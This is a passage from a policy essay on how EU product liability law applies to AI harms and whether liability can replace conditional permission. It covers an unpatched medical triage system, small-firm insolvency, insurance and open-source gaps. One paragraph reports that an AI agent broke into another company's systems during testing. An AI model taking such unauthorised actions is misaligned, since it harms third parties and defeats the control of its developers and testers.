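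If the clinic refused a patch, the patient can sue it for negligence under national law. The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions. The vendor's liability depends on when the flaw arose. If the system already misranked stroke symptoms at release, the vendor remains liable, because another party's failure to act doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes. Only carelessness by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce it. If the patch dealt with a danger that arose later, such as a new kind of attack, the vendor can probably escape liability by showing that it supplied the patch and the clinic didn't install it.

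This defence assumes that the vendor could not install the patch itself, which would be hard to argue if the vendor hosted the system and let the clinic stay on a pinned version. The clinic might also have had a good reason to wait, such as a failed test of the patched version. Both sides would need dated records of the warning, the clinic's decision and any tests. Someone would also have to run the patient's message through the patched system to see whether the patch would have helped.

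### Whether liability can replace conditional permission

Liability covers many harms that emergency powers do not. One patient's injury would not justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, but it could support a claim for compensation. Liability also gives companies a reason to repair faults that no regulator has noticed. It works best when the company responsible is easy to find and can afford to pay.

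A small company may not be able to pay for the harm its system causes. Suppose a company has €5 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing €500 million in harm. The expected harm is €5 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay €50,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for €1 million a year would greatly benefit the public, but the company would lose money by buying it. The twelve-person company that sells access to a model without safeguards could be in this position.

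Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have more to lose and could refuse cover to a company with weak safeguards. In effect, the company would need its insurer's permission to operate. However, insurers may exclude the largest risks or charge more than a small firm can pay. If a liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, the directive allows but doesn't require EU countries to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money.

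Liability is useless against a modifier whom nobody can identify, and someone can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result anonymously. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for the product's defects, but victims of a criminal who runs the model at home would have nobody to sue.

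Some harm is too large to compensate. No company could make up for the deaths and damage from an engineered pandemic. Governments already accept this about nuclear power. International treaties make a plant's operator liable even when it is not at fault and require it to carry insurance, but governments still license and inspect the plant.

An AI system can also cause harm before it is released. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a growing debate over who should answer for damage that AI agents cause during testing. Even if the directive had been in force in July, it would have given Hugging Face no remedy for the break-in by OpenAI's agent, because it compensates only people, not companies. A manufacturer also has a defence if it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since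 suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

Regulators should therefore use liability alongside conditional permission, and the two can reinforce each other. If the law required the vendor to test each model update and record which version answered, a patient could point to a missed test instead of explaining how a neural network works internally. Under the directive, breaking such a mandatory safety rule would create a presumption that the system was defective. A regulator's recall of a system would also count as evidence but would not create a presumption by itself. A valid permission would protect the vendor from a claim only if obeying the law had made the system defective.
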